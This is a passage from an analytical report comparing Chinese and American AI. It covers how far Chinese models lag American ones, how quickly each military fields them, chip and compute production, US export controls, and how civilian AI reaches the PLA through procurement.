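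If the system mistook only one vehicle in 10,000, there would be about one false alert. But to be 95 per cent confident of an error rate that low, testers would have to see it classify about 30,000 ordinary vehicles without a mistake. They would need to repeat much of this for different weather and sensors, and whenever the enemy changed its camouflage or decoys.

The last requirement is trained people. Horowitz argued that armed forces would need staff who can check that AI is reliable, and that operators would use it only if it worked at least as well as what they already had. Operators have to learn when the system tends to fail, which takes practice with their own equipment. China can't copy that experience from the United States, but American units also have to acquire it themselves, however good their models are.

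## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

A follower's lag is easier to measure in AI models than in fighters or battleships, because developers in both countries sell access to their models or publish them, and anyone can run the same tests on both. Model lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model reaching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months.

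### Raschka's 64 and 93 days

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) compared open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) are public, with proprietary ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the day a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

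When Raschka wrote on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By the time Raschka wrote, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that level, and the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

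Moonshot took 64 days to publish a model as good as Fable 5.1, but by 3 December the best open-weight model was only as good as the best American model of 93 days before. The lag had grown because, counted this way, it increases by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops suddenly. Raschka gave Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, a lag of 95 days when its weights came out in July. If no better open-weight model had appeared before November, the lag would have grown to more than six months before falling to 64 days.

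The average lag over every day is longer than the lag on release days because a developer falls further behind between releases. If a developer publishes a new model every four months, and each is two months behind when released, its lag averages four months.

The lag also depends on which date counts as the model's release. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports trying the model through Moonshot's own servers on 23 October, 12 days before the weights came out. Using that date, the lag was only 52 days. An army would probably want the weights so that it could run the model on its own computers, but a Chinese company could give them to the PLA before releasing them to the public.

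### Other estimates

Epoch AI, a research group, has used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, to compare both Chinese and open-weight models with the most advanced American ones. The US government's estimate comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another Chinese company, in April. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, just after Moonshot announced the model on 16 July.

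| Source | What it measured | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model on each day | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model on each day | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
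| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Epoch AI's average lag of seven months includes a period when Chinese developers were just starting. The longest lag was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it on the index in May 2024.

The four-month figure for 2026 depends on a generous definition of a tie, and other methods applied to nearly the same data give longer lags. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older American one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score raises the lag to six months. A rougher method divides the average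 difference in scores, 8 points, by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, and gives about seven months.

Open-weight models and Chinese models are different categories, with different lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, while Chinese models trailed by about seven. One likely reason is that some of the best open-weight models were American. Raschka put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the frontier in 2024.

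### Which tests and which models

CAISI's estimate of eight months is the longest recent one, mainly because of the tests it chose. On the tests that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and included some that were not public. On CAISI's tests overall, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The gap varied widely by task. In a university mathematics competition, V4 Pro and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

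CAISI estimated the lag from the test results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − δ. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI can therefore place all the models on one scale and measure the lag from the date when American models passed V4 Pro's ability.

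DeepSeek may not have had China's best model that month. Like CAISI, Epoch AI scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro slightly below GPT-5. But it gave a higher score to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, which also scored above an American model from October 2025. By those scores, China trailed the United States by about six and a half months.

Public tests probably understate how far Chinese models trail American ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train towards a test once they know what is in it, and Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies whose versions can perform worse than the originals.

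The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes reward different skills. According to scaling01, 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index is short programming problems and agentic tasks, both strengths of Kimi K3. The Epoch index estimates each test's difficulty from the results, much as CAISI does. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 between American models from 5 February and 5 March, which supports the longer estimate of four to five months.

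News coverage emphasised the results more flattering to China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at building the visible parts of websites on the comparison site Arena. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had already described the gap as effectively closed, because the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in Arena's ratings in March. Those ratings are around 1,500, so the lead was about 40 points, which means that people preferred the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. This measures how much users notice the difference, and can't easily be converted into a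 lag in months.

The lag may be shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each of which began when a leading laboratory found a new method and jumped ahead. It reports that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Another new method could therefore widen the gap again for a while. A reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability in late 2026 is three to six months. The low end comes from Raschka's figures, and the high end allows for public tests hiding half of the gap.

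### Cybersecurity

China's lag is longer in cybersecurity, which has more direct military uses than most of what these indexes test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the older GLM-5.2 matched American models from four months earlier on short tasks but was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that required many steps. For most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

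The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure each model's abilities rather than what it would do for an ordinary customer.

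GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading public models at finding known flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Chinese developers might be further behind in cybersecurity because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies restrict what their models will say about hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about it. Moonshot also deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The PLA could presumably ask for a version without that limit, so tests of the public model may understate what Moonshot could supply.

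A model that is six months behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Unreleased models

These estimates exclude unreleased American models, so they can understate China's lag. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners had access from 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has a similar score, on 9 June. Measuring from February instead of June would add three and a half months to China's lag at that level of ability.

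Developers sometimes release a model but hold back its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI announced that it would at first give only trusted testers the strongest cybersecurity functions of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Chinese companies, like American ones, may have private models that are better than their public ones, and outsiders know even less about the Chinese ones. But scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could add a month to the true gap. If a government can use a company's models before the public can, its lead is longer than public test scores show.

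### From model lag to fielded lag

Fielding time is the time from a model's release to its regular use by military units. Suppose an American company releases a model on day 0 and American units are using it after A months. A Chinese company releases an equally good model after L months, and the PLA needs another C months to field it. Chinese units then have that level of ability after L + C months, so they are L + C − A months behind:

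**fielded lag = model lag + Chinese fielding time − American fielding time**

A negative result means that China fields the ability first.

How far Chinese units trail American ones depends on the lag between the two countries' models and on how long each military takes to field them. The figures in the following two examples are assumptions. If Chinese models trail by three months, the PLA needs six months to field a model and the American military needs twelve, Chinese units are three months ahead (3 + 6 − 12 = −3). If the model lag is eight months, the PLA still needs six and the American military needs only one, Chinese units are 13 months behind (8 + 6 − 1 = 13). The Pentagon's own goal for fielding new models is about one month.

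The next table keeps the PLA's fielding time at six months and varies the other two inputs. The results are in months, and the inputs are still assumptions.

| Model lag | US fielding time: 1 month | US fielding time: 6 months | US fielding time: 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 3 | −3 |
| 5 months | 10 | 5 | −1 |
| 8 months | 13 | 8 | 2 |

The result changes by five months between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these model lags, and by eleven months between the slowest and fastest American fielding times. The disagreement between Raschka and CAISI therefore matters less here than how quickly each military adopts new models.

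The model lag in this formula has to be the lag on release day, which is 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Using 93 days would count 29 days twice, because any time the PLA spends preparing to use the model after 4 November already counts as Chinese fielding time.

American fielding time is negative if the military gets a model before the public does. For example, if the model lag is three months, China takes six months to field a model, and the American military starts using its model two months before public release, the fielded lag is 3 + 6 + 2 = 11 months.

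The formula only covers when units start using a given level of ability. It doesn't account for how many units have it, whether they have enough computers to run it, or how well they use it. China could field a model three months early in one brigade and still benefit less than an American force that introduced a comparable one everywhere a year later.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

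The strongest recent evidence that a lead of months can matter comes from codebreaking. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Before the announcement, the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

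The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so software patches will not remove them and users have to switch to different encryption. The companies recommend the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on other mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic's earlier findings had been less serious. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details. In December, the two companies withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms.

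While the United States knows about such a weakness and China does not, the United States can replace its own encryption, and China has no particular reason to hurry to do the same. If the weakness were practical to exploit, the United States could also read Chinese messages in the meantime, although there is no public evidence that it has done so. Switching later would not protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded, so a lead of a few months could give access to years of secrets.

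The size of this advantage is unclear. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency, which protects American military communications, issued a notice on 2 December calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

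The lead may also be short. Two American companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, which suggests that the discoveries came from the general ability of the newest models rather than one team's lucky idea. A Chinese company could then expect similar results once its models were as good, and it now knows from the announcement that the search is worthwhile. The companies themselves warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their timetable gives organisations almost seven months to switch, from 5 December to the end of June 2027. If Chinese models needed four months to reach the necessary level, Chinese researchers could find the weaknesses while many American organisations were still switching. If they needed ten months, organisations that had met the timetable would already be safe.

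### Months of lag and years of adoption

Most military uses of AI, unlike codebreaking, require retraining many people. A small team of specialists can exploit a mathematical discovery on its own, but a new way of planning operations has to reach thousands of officers. If that takes about fifteen years, as the US Navy's adoption of radio did, a lag of three to eight months in models is less than 5 per cent of the time.

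The length of earlier lags is also a poor guide to who gained in the end. Germany began its first dreadnought less than two years after Britain did, but lost the naval race. It gained more from tanks than Britain did, even though it formed its first panzer divisions nineteen years after Britain first used tanks.

AI models, however, become outdated much faster than warships. A battleship took two or three years to build, so Germany could begin its own dreadnoughts before Britain had many in service. Anthropic released a better model than Fable 5.1 within about three months. So although China's lag of a few months is shorter than Germany's was with the dreadnought, it can amount to a whole generation of models. The American lead could also grow if better models speed up AI research, which depends partly on who has the chips.

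Whether an older model is good enough depends on the task. A supply unit predicting which spare parts it will need might do just as well with last spring's model, much as V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 in the mathematics competition. Hackers attacking a defended network compete directly with the other side's models, and defenders with a newer model may find and fix the flaws first. Hackers can also start using a new model within days, so almost all of China's six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity would carry over to the systems it fields.

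## Computing power and export controls

China is much further behind the United States in compute than in models. Its best models trail by a few months, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. How much this hurts the PLA depends on what it needs compute for.

### Training, running and research

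Developers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves many of them idle.

Running a model for one user takes far less compute than training it, but the total grows with the number of users and hours of use. Processing a request is mostly arithmetic. The chips then generate the answer a fragment at a time, fetching the model's parameters from memory again for each fragment. Fast memory therefore matters as much as arithmetic speed, and China is short of it.

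The newest use of computing power is research by AI agents, programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. Agents write code, launch experiments and read the results. A laboratory needs compute for the agents and more for their experiments, so it can nearly always use extra chips. A country with few chips could concentrate them on training one excellent model and still lack enough to offer it to many users or run many copies for research.

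### American and Chinese totals

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By the same count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, while China's share had fallen. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI's use at about a tenth of that, or about twice what all Chinese companies had owned at the end of 2025.

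These figures count chips by owner, so China's share excludes the American chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. That share also looks larger when measured by electrical power. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's ownership data, puts it at around 11 per cent. If both shares are right, Chinese-owned chips draw about twice as much power as the world average for the same amount of computing.

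### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

A company's compute output is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each. The figures below are based on Epoch AI's estimates for 2026. The per-chip figure for the 910C is calculated backward from the total.

| | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
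| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Huawei produces 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia (880,000 divided by 23 million), because Nvidia makes about four times as many chips and each is six to seven times as powerful. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimated 4 per cent for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips. It forecast 2 per cent for 2027.

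Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of domestic production, which would put the Chinese total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. But Google, Amazon and AMD also add to the American total.

### Why Huawei can't make more

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is weaker on this measure than last year's 910C. The 910C contained two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and has shrunk the dies to about 400 square millimetres.

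Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is e^(−DA), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18 per cent of dies of about 660 square millimetres.

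SMIC also can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

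Memory is the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips for now. These chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. China's own HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM and so are better at processing prompts than at generating answers. Manufacturing capacity for the processors is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month in 2026, of which Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 in the firm's baseline forecast.

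If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output of computing power would be nearly 200 times larger in 2026, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to narrow the HBM gap to elevenfold by 2028. But Nvidia's chips would by then do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte, so its output would still be about a hundred times larger. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

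Software adds to the difficulty. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area, but there are too few results from real workloads to know how well such large systems perform.

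### Electricity

Connecting more chips takes more power, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. It can therefore accept the higher power use of Huawei's 384-chip system, which draws nearly four times as much as Nvidia's comparable one, according to Tom's Hardware.

But electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. If each of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes this year needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, running them all around the clock would take about 20 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.2 per cent of China's generation. China could power many times more chips than Huawei can make, so its electricity would become a real advantage only if the chip shortage eased.

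### American export rules since 2025

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips then went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

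In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the rules on direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. To qualify, a chip needs a "total processing performance" below 21,000, measured as its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit. A company may send China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and controls on military buyers still apply.

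In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing began letting some in during August, case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

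An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal more than two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year in computing power. Beijing is holding them back to reduce China's dependence on American technology. This suggests that compute is not China's most urgent problem. Chinese leaders may expect Washington to cut off supplies again and want Huawei to have customers in the meantime.

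The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented computing power. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

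The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Internet companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run such systems and also develop AI models, so American officials may find it hard to tell what a rented chip is being used for.

Congress may tighten the rules again. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and House and Senate leaders have agreed to put it in the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that the package also covers chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Those restrictions could matter more in the long run, because China needs such machines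 to make better chips of its own.

### Signs of a shortage

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, apparently because it didn't have enough compute to run the model for everyone who wanted to pay. The shortage limited the model's quality less than its availability, since Moonshot had enough compute to train a model a few months behind the best American ones.

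Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Chinese laboratories with military ties had sought Nvidia chips. Huawei's products evidently did not meet all their needs, although the laboratories may have managed with what they had.

Low revenue may also be part of the explanation. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. With so much less revenue, they could not buy as many chips as their American rivals even if the United States lifted every restriction. But the chip shortage may itself be reducing their revenue, because a company without enough chips may have to turn customers away.

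### Shipyards and small models

Supporters of export controls think a follower needs compute to exploit AI, just as it once needed shipyards to exploit the battleship. The Commerce Department's November rule rests on a similar view. It lists advanced weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the activities that large amounts of compute could support.

By this standard China is in a far worse position than Germany was. Germany had about 59 per cent of Britain's modern capital ships in August 1914 and still lost the naval race. Chinese companies own about 7 per cent as much AI compute as the five large American companies.

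But shipyards had to build every battleship separately, while a developer can train a model once and copy it for almost nothing. The United States also depends on Taiwan, where one manufacturer, TSMC, makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models (Stanford HAI, 2026). A war over the island would probably stop TSMC's deliveries, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC might continue its own. The United States would still have most of the world's existing chips, so it would lose its advantage over years rather than weeks.

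Sceptics of the shipyard comparison argue that much military AI consists of small models on drones and sensors. A drone has to recognise its target even when the enemy jams its link to a data centre, so the model must run on board. Phone chips are powerful enough for many such models, and Huawei already sells tens of millions of phones with its own chips. A standard wafer holds about 460 chips the size of Huawei's phone processor. If 70 per cent of them work, 1,000 wafers would yield about 320,000 drone processors. Those wafers would take up less than 2 per cent of SMIC's monthly advanced capacity, so American chip controls do little to limit this kind of weapon.

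The two sides are mostly talking about different uses. The figures in this table are rough guesses, except the frontier training figure of tens of thousands of chips, which comes from Epoch AI.

| Military use | Where the model runs | Data-centre chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets from a drone | On the drone | Up to a few hundred, to train the model |
| Predicting which spare parts units will need | A base or headquarters | Tens |
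| Summarising reports and drafting plans | Military data centre | Thousands |
| Searching satellite images and intercepted messages | Military data centre | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| Finding software flaws and breaking codes | Large data centre | Tens of thousands, and more would help |
| Training a frontier model | Large data centre | Tens of thousands or more |

Staff work needs relatively little compute. Suppose 16 H100-equivalents can run one copy of a large open-weight model for 100 officers at once. Serving 50,000 officers at once would take 500 copies and 8,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026. The government could also give the PLA priority over civilian customers, so officers could keep using Moonshot's models even when a national shortage forces the company to turn subscribers away.

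The shipyard comparison works better for cyberattacks and codebreaking. Twice as many AI agents can examine twice as much software, and the side with more chips can search for flaws in its own systems while attacking the other side's. Intelligence agencies that want to use a model to process every intercepted message also need more chips as the number of messages grows. China's chip shortage would hurt it most in these areas, where its strength in making cheap hardware is also less useful.

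### Whether automated research widens the lead

Compute could also matter indirectly, by speeding up AI research. If AI agents do much of the research, a country with more chips can run more agents, build better models and then use those models as better agents. The United States, which leads China by only a few months today, might then widen its lead.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and automated research could take a great deal of compute. If each human researcher at a laboratory used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day, and an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, that money would pay for 50 H100s running around the clock. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would then need up to 50,000 H100-equivalents for its agents, not counting the compute for experiments. That is about 2.5 per cent of the compute OpenAI uses, but 5 per cent of all the compute Chinese companies owned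 at the end of 2025.

If agents took over a share s of all research work and did it instantly, the rest would take 1 − s of the original time, so research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If s were 50 per cent, research would go twice as fast. The real speed-up would be smaller, because people still choose and check the tasks, and experiments take time however quickly an agent sets them up.

A smaller speed-up could still widen the American lead. If China starts four months behind and American progress becomes 1.3 times as fast while Chinese progress stays the same, then after two years Chinese models would be as good as American models from 8.6 months earlier (24 − 20/1.3). If American progress became twice as fast, the lead would be 14 months. But if both countries became 1.3 times as fast, the lead would eventually shrink to about three months (4/1.3), because China would make the same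 amount of progress in less time. The argument therefore depends on whether a shortage of chips would stop Chinese laboratories from speeding up as much as American ones.

Those who expect the gap to stay short reply that followers can learn from published methods and open-weight models without repeating the leaders' failed experiments, so they need less compute to reach the same level. Recent history supports this argument, since China's share of the world's compute has fallen while its models' lag has not grown and may have shrunk.

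But the reply relies too much on open weights. The leading American developers keep their weights private and the best open-weight model is Chinese, so open weights mostly help Chinese laboratories learn from one another. They learn from American laboratories through published papers, people who change jobs, and the answers of American models they can use. A laboratory that kept its best research agents for its own staff and stopped publishing its methods would give followers much less to copy.

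American laboratories can't keep adding compute at their current rate indefinitely. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a growing share of it. Once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes new chips, and spending on AI equipment and buildings is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Chinese laboratories could then find it easier to keep up, unless automated research had already made American models much more efficient.

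## How Chinese civilian AI reaches the military

Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba develop most of China's best AI models, mainly for civilian customers. For the PLA to benefit, someone has to install the models on military networks and connect them to military data and equipment. China's policy of military-civil fusion is supposed to make this happen.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy of military-civil fusion back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current name in 2007. Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, has put more emphasis on transfers in the opposite direction, from civilian companies and universities to the armed forces. The three researchers work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging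 Technology (CSET), which has published two studies based on thousands of PLA procurement documents.

### From product to purchase

A civilian product usually reaches the PLA in five steps. A company develops it, a PLA unit publishes a request for something similar, a supplier wins a short contract, the supplier delivers a prototype, and the PLA either buys more or drops the project.

The state helps with the first step by paying some of the developers' costs. In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help leading Chinese AI developers bear heavy losses. The committees' Republican chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in the United States, and they describe this support mainly as a way to win foreign customers. But the support also gives the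 PLA models that the military did not have to pay to develop. China also offers subsidies and tax incentives to companies that adapt civilian products for military use, according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, which summarises an article by CSET researchers.

The PLA publishes many of its requests on a procurement website, where companies can bid. A company that wants to make weapons or their main parts has traditionally needed a production licence, approval as a military supplier and a secrecy clearance, which can take a small firm a long time to get. The PLA often requires less for software and small equipment. It also finds suppliers through contests. Since 2014, for example, it has held a competition for unmanned ground vehicles that is open to universities and private companies.

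Most of the contracts are small, but McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that does well on an openly tendered contract may get access to others that the PLA offers by invitation or to a single supplier. Such contracts can be more profitable than civilian sales, and registered suppliers can also receive subsidies.

Many follow-on contracts are not public, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a prototype led to further orders. One exception is Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016 by an engineer who had helped design the J-10 fighter at a state-owned institute. Two provincial-level governments invested in it. Tengden sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon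 system.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, had a language model check each notice against a definition of "AI-related", and settled disagreements by hand. 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract.

The researchers then looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parents. They classed a company as a state-owned enterprise if it said it was state-owned, and otherwise as a nontraditional vendor. The third category, research institutions, is mostly universities. In the table below, the number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is calculated from their total and average values, and the percentages are shares of what the 338 organisations won.

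| | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) | $170,000 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | about 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) | $161,000 |

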